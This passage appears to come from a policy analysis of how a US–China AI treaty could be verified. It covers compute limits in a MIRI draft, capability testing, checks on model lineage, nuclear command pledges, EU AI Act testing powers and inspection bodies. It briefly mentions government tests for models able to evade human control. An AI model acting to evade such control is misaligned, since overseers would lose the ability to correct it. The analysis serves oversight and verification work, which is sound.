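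Even with perfect equipment, a signed score is useful in a treaty only if both states helped choose the questions and the pass mark. Dong, the Tsinghua researcher, objects that American institutions write most of the standards for judging frontier models, and do so for American companies' products. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably suspect that a threshold had been set to suit those companies, and an American negotiator could have the same worry about a test written in Beijing.

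The claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability is much harder to support. Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of AI verification.

Governments do search seriously for such abilities. Since April 2024, America's National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Such a test can draw on the best experts, but a rival can't inspect the questions and has little reason to accept the result. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share approaches to testing for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. This would help each side judge the other's tests without seeing every question.

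A treaty can still use these searches if it claims only that an agreed team tried and failed to bring out the ability.

### Why drafts limit computing power

A limit on what models can do would address the danger directly. To verify it, inspectors would have to find every model a state runs and elicit each one's full capabilities. Many draft treaties instead limit the computing power used in training.

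Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. The amount of computing is easy to estimate in advance. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors who know the plan can stop the run before it starts.

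The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Approval in writing from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, with approved methods only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, apart from agreed exceptions |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

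Some models already in use exceed the top limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

A separate rule on hardware supports these limits. States would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days, and update their register of chips at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a small undeclared cluster could train a minor model, but it would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>.

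Limits on training also aim to prevent a dangerous model from being built. Once a state has one, inspectors also have to control how the state uses it, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. In effect, a computing limit replaces a claim about behaviour that is hard to verify with claims about chips and the work they do.

Earlier treaties also limited things that were easy to measure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the yield of underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Displacement and yield are inexact measures of military power, but limiting them left the parties less to argue about than banning "dangerous" ships or bombs would have.

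### How loose is the proxy?

As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less computing to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the ban would have to start at about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to stop models as capable as those it stops at 10<sup>24</sup> today. The hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one, which would bring some ordinary computers under inspection.

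To avoid this, the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* supports the same policy because progress in computing, algorithms or data can offset limits on the other two. But verifying such a ban means monitoring people as well as machines, and the draft suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring may be feasible, but many democracies would find it hard to accept.

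Ansari's review of hardware controls cites research by Puri, who found that models well below the usual computing thresholds can also pose significant risks. Puri warned that lowering the thresholds to catch these models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. Another analyst cited in the review calls the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations "structurally obsolete", because developers can now make strong reasoning models with a fraction of the computing that earlier ones needed.

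A finished model can also become more capable without further training. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models gain new abilities when they use more computing on each answer, and AISI also found this in its cyber tests. A limit on training doesn't affect these gains.

The case for limiting only training has weakened since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough for their use alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. According to IFP, an American think tank, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 entails that frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research. If so, a state could comply with every limit on training while using its existing models to do the prohibited research. Inspectors would then have to verify which models the state is running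 and what it is using them for.

Daley still defends verifying computing in the near term, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley's example is an agreement that requires states to declare large runs in advance and accept monitoring, but doesn't cap the size of the runs. A loose proxy does less harm in such an agreement because crossing the threshold leads to closer inspection rather than a ban.

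The MIRI draft partly remedies this with behavioural tests. Its technical body could test models trained within the limits and lower the limits if those models turned out to be too capable. The tests would only have to show when the proxy had become too loose, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

The equipment to enforce the limits is mostly unfinished. Ansari found that most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that the ones governments could deploy now are of limited use in a treaty.

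### Descent from a restricted model

A treaty might let developers release some models' weights to the public while restricting others. Inspectors would then need to know whether a released model was a modified copy of a restricted one.

The question also arises in the MIRI draft, which would let a developer use up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a new model but only 10<sup>23</sup> to train an older one further. A developer who passed off a modified old model as a new one would therefore get ten times the allowance. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that were trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and that a developer could start from. Many of these have public weights, which nobody can withdraw.

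Comparing weights can reveal ordinary fine-tuning, but it may miss a disguised copy. A record of the whole training run, beginning with random weights, would be better evidence. For runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the draft gives inspectors supervised access to the training code and data, and lets them ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages. They could re-run a sample of the training steps to check that the record was genuine.

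Nobody has tried this between rival states. Even a genuine record might not show distillation from the restricted model, and smaller runs would have no record. If inspectors saw the training, a developer can therefore support the claim that its released model didn't start from the restricted model's weights, but it is much harder to support the claim that the released model learned nothing from the restricted one.

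### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's briefing, published before the autumn 2026 summits, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

None of the technical methods can verify that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a model detects an apparent attack, ranks the possible responses and recommends a launch, and an officer has four minutes to approve it. The officer formally makes the decision, but may have no time to question the model's advice. To check for this, inspectors would have to observe how officers work in a real crisis. They would also need access to the command network, which no nuclear power is likely to give a rival because it could help the rival disable the network.

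States can describe their procedures to each other and let their officers discuss them. This gives some reassurance, and both governments have their own reasons not to hand such a decision to a machine. But a treaty should call the promise a pledge and not imply that anyone can check it.

Communication may help more than inspection with a related danger. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The notification system for serious AI incidents described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) could let each government quickly ask the other whether it had.

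### What existing law requires

The European Union has the clearest legal power to test models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when a company's documents don't give enough information or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Companies that refuse access, or give misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

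The Act relies less on computing power than the MIRI draft does. It allows developers to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but presumes that such a model poses systemic risk and therefore imposes extra duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a company to prove that the model it gives the Commission is the one it serves to customers. A company that lied about this could face a fine, but the Commission would first have to discover the lie. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems rival states would most want to check.

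The other two powers have weaker arrangements. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but Asia Society notes that participation is voluntary. CAISI, the government's main testing body, can't block a release. China still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the rules in all three places rely on developers to document and report their own models' capabilities, which doesn't replace outside verification. No law in any of them appears to require proof that the evaluated model is the one in use.

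### How much doubt will a state accept?

Even the best methods leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. The 1963 test-ban talks show how this can go wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

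Suppose the instruments left 50 doubtful tremors a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. By the usual formula for deterrence, three inspections would be enough to deter the test if the cheat stood to lose about 16 times as much from exposure as it would gain from the test, and seven would be enough if it stood to lose about six times as much. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but they couldn't tell either government how much a secret test was worth or how much the other side feared exposure.

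Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable doubt. The parties also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed to produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that would have needed intrusive inspections.

Politicians can also exploit doubt. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work. Opponents of a test ban assumed the worst and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and the consequences of being caught. Science alone couldn't settle which standard was right.

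Daley expects the same argument over AI and describes how it could escalate. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run may also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power from the same data.

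Daley suggests designing monitoring equipment so that the inspected state can check what the equipment collects, keeps and reveals. Cankaya's optical splitter is a simple example, since it gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI would need a much faster version.

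### What inspection bodies suggest

Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile plant for 13 years. The chemical weapons treaty instead has a permanent international body with its own inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compared such arrangements across 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to two-party treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with many parties used an international body's inspectors in about 47 per cent of cases. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably rely on their own inspectors, while a global one would need a new organisation.

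International bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility. Between visits it relies on equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Monitoring between visits is a reasonable approach for declared data centres too, because a state could swap AI models within minutes after an inspector leaves.

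Inspections at undeclared sites are harder to arrange. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had 5,000 buildings large enough to hide a small data centre, 20 random visits would have a 0.4 per cent chance of including any particular one, so the inspections are useful only when a whistleblower or an intelligence agency identifies a site. They also need the agreement of every member of the draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council vote to stop it.

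Even a strong inspection rule may go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that certain anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. Automatic triggers would also avoid the veto, but they would need a low rate of false alarms.

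An AI inspectorate would also have trouble finding staff. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical bodies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would need to revise its procedures constantly, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The chemical weapons treaty's procedures, by contrast, have mostly lasted since 1997.

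*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. Krawec rated a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers were rated moderately feasible. Complete inventories of the hardware in each data centre were rated low because no international body has the power to demand them. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, whose limits depend on such an inventory of chips.

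*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that, with preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. They would first need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to fill its gaps quickly if governments later wanted to.

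### The view from Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and US governments both worry about losing control of AI but favour different safeguards, according to Reuters' *China, US share AI-control concerns but favour different safeguards* (2026). Their objections to each other's proposals are closely related. Dong explains that Beijing sees tests built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong also thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as tools of industrial policy. For Washington, a promise to develop AI safely gives little reassurance without outside verification.

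American officials also worry about being the only side to stop. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this answer to argue for better verification. Dong, who reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side, thinks AI verification should begin before states trust each other, as arms verification did during the Cold War.

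These positions allow joint work on methods even while the two governments disagree about limits. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. In practice, it is hard to find people who can speak for each side. Asia Society points out that officials often have either authority or expertise in model testing, but not both. It expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to lead to a flexible set of arrangements, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.
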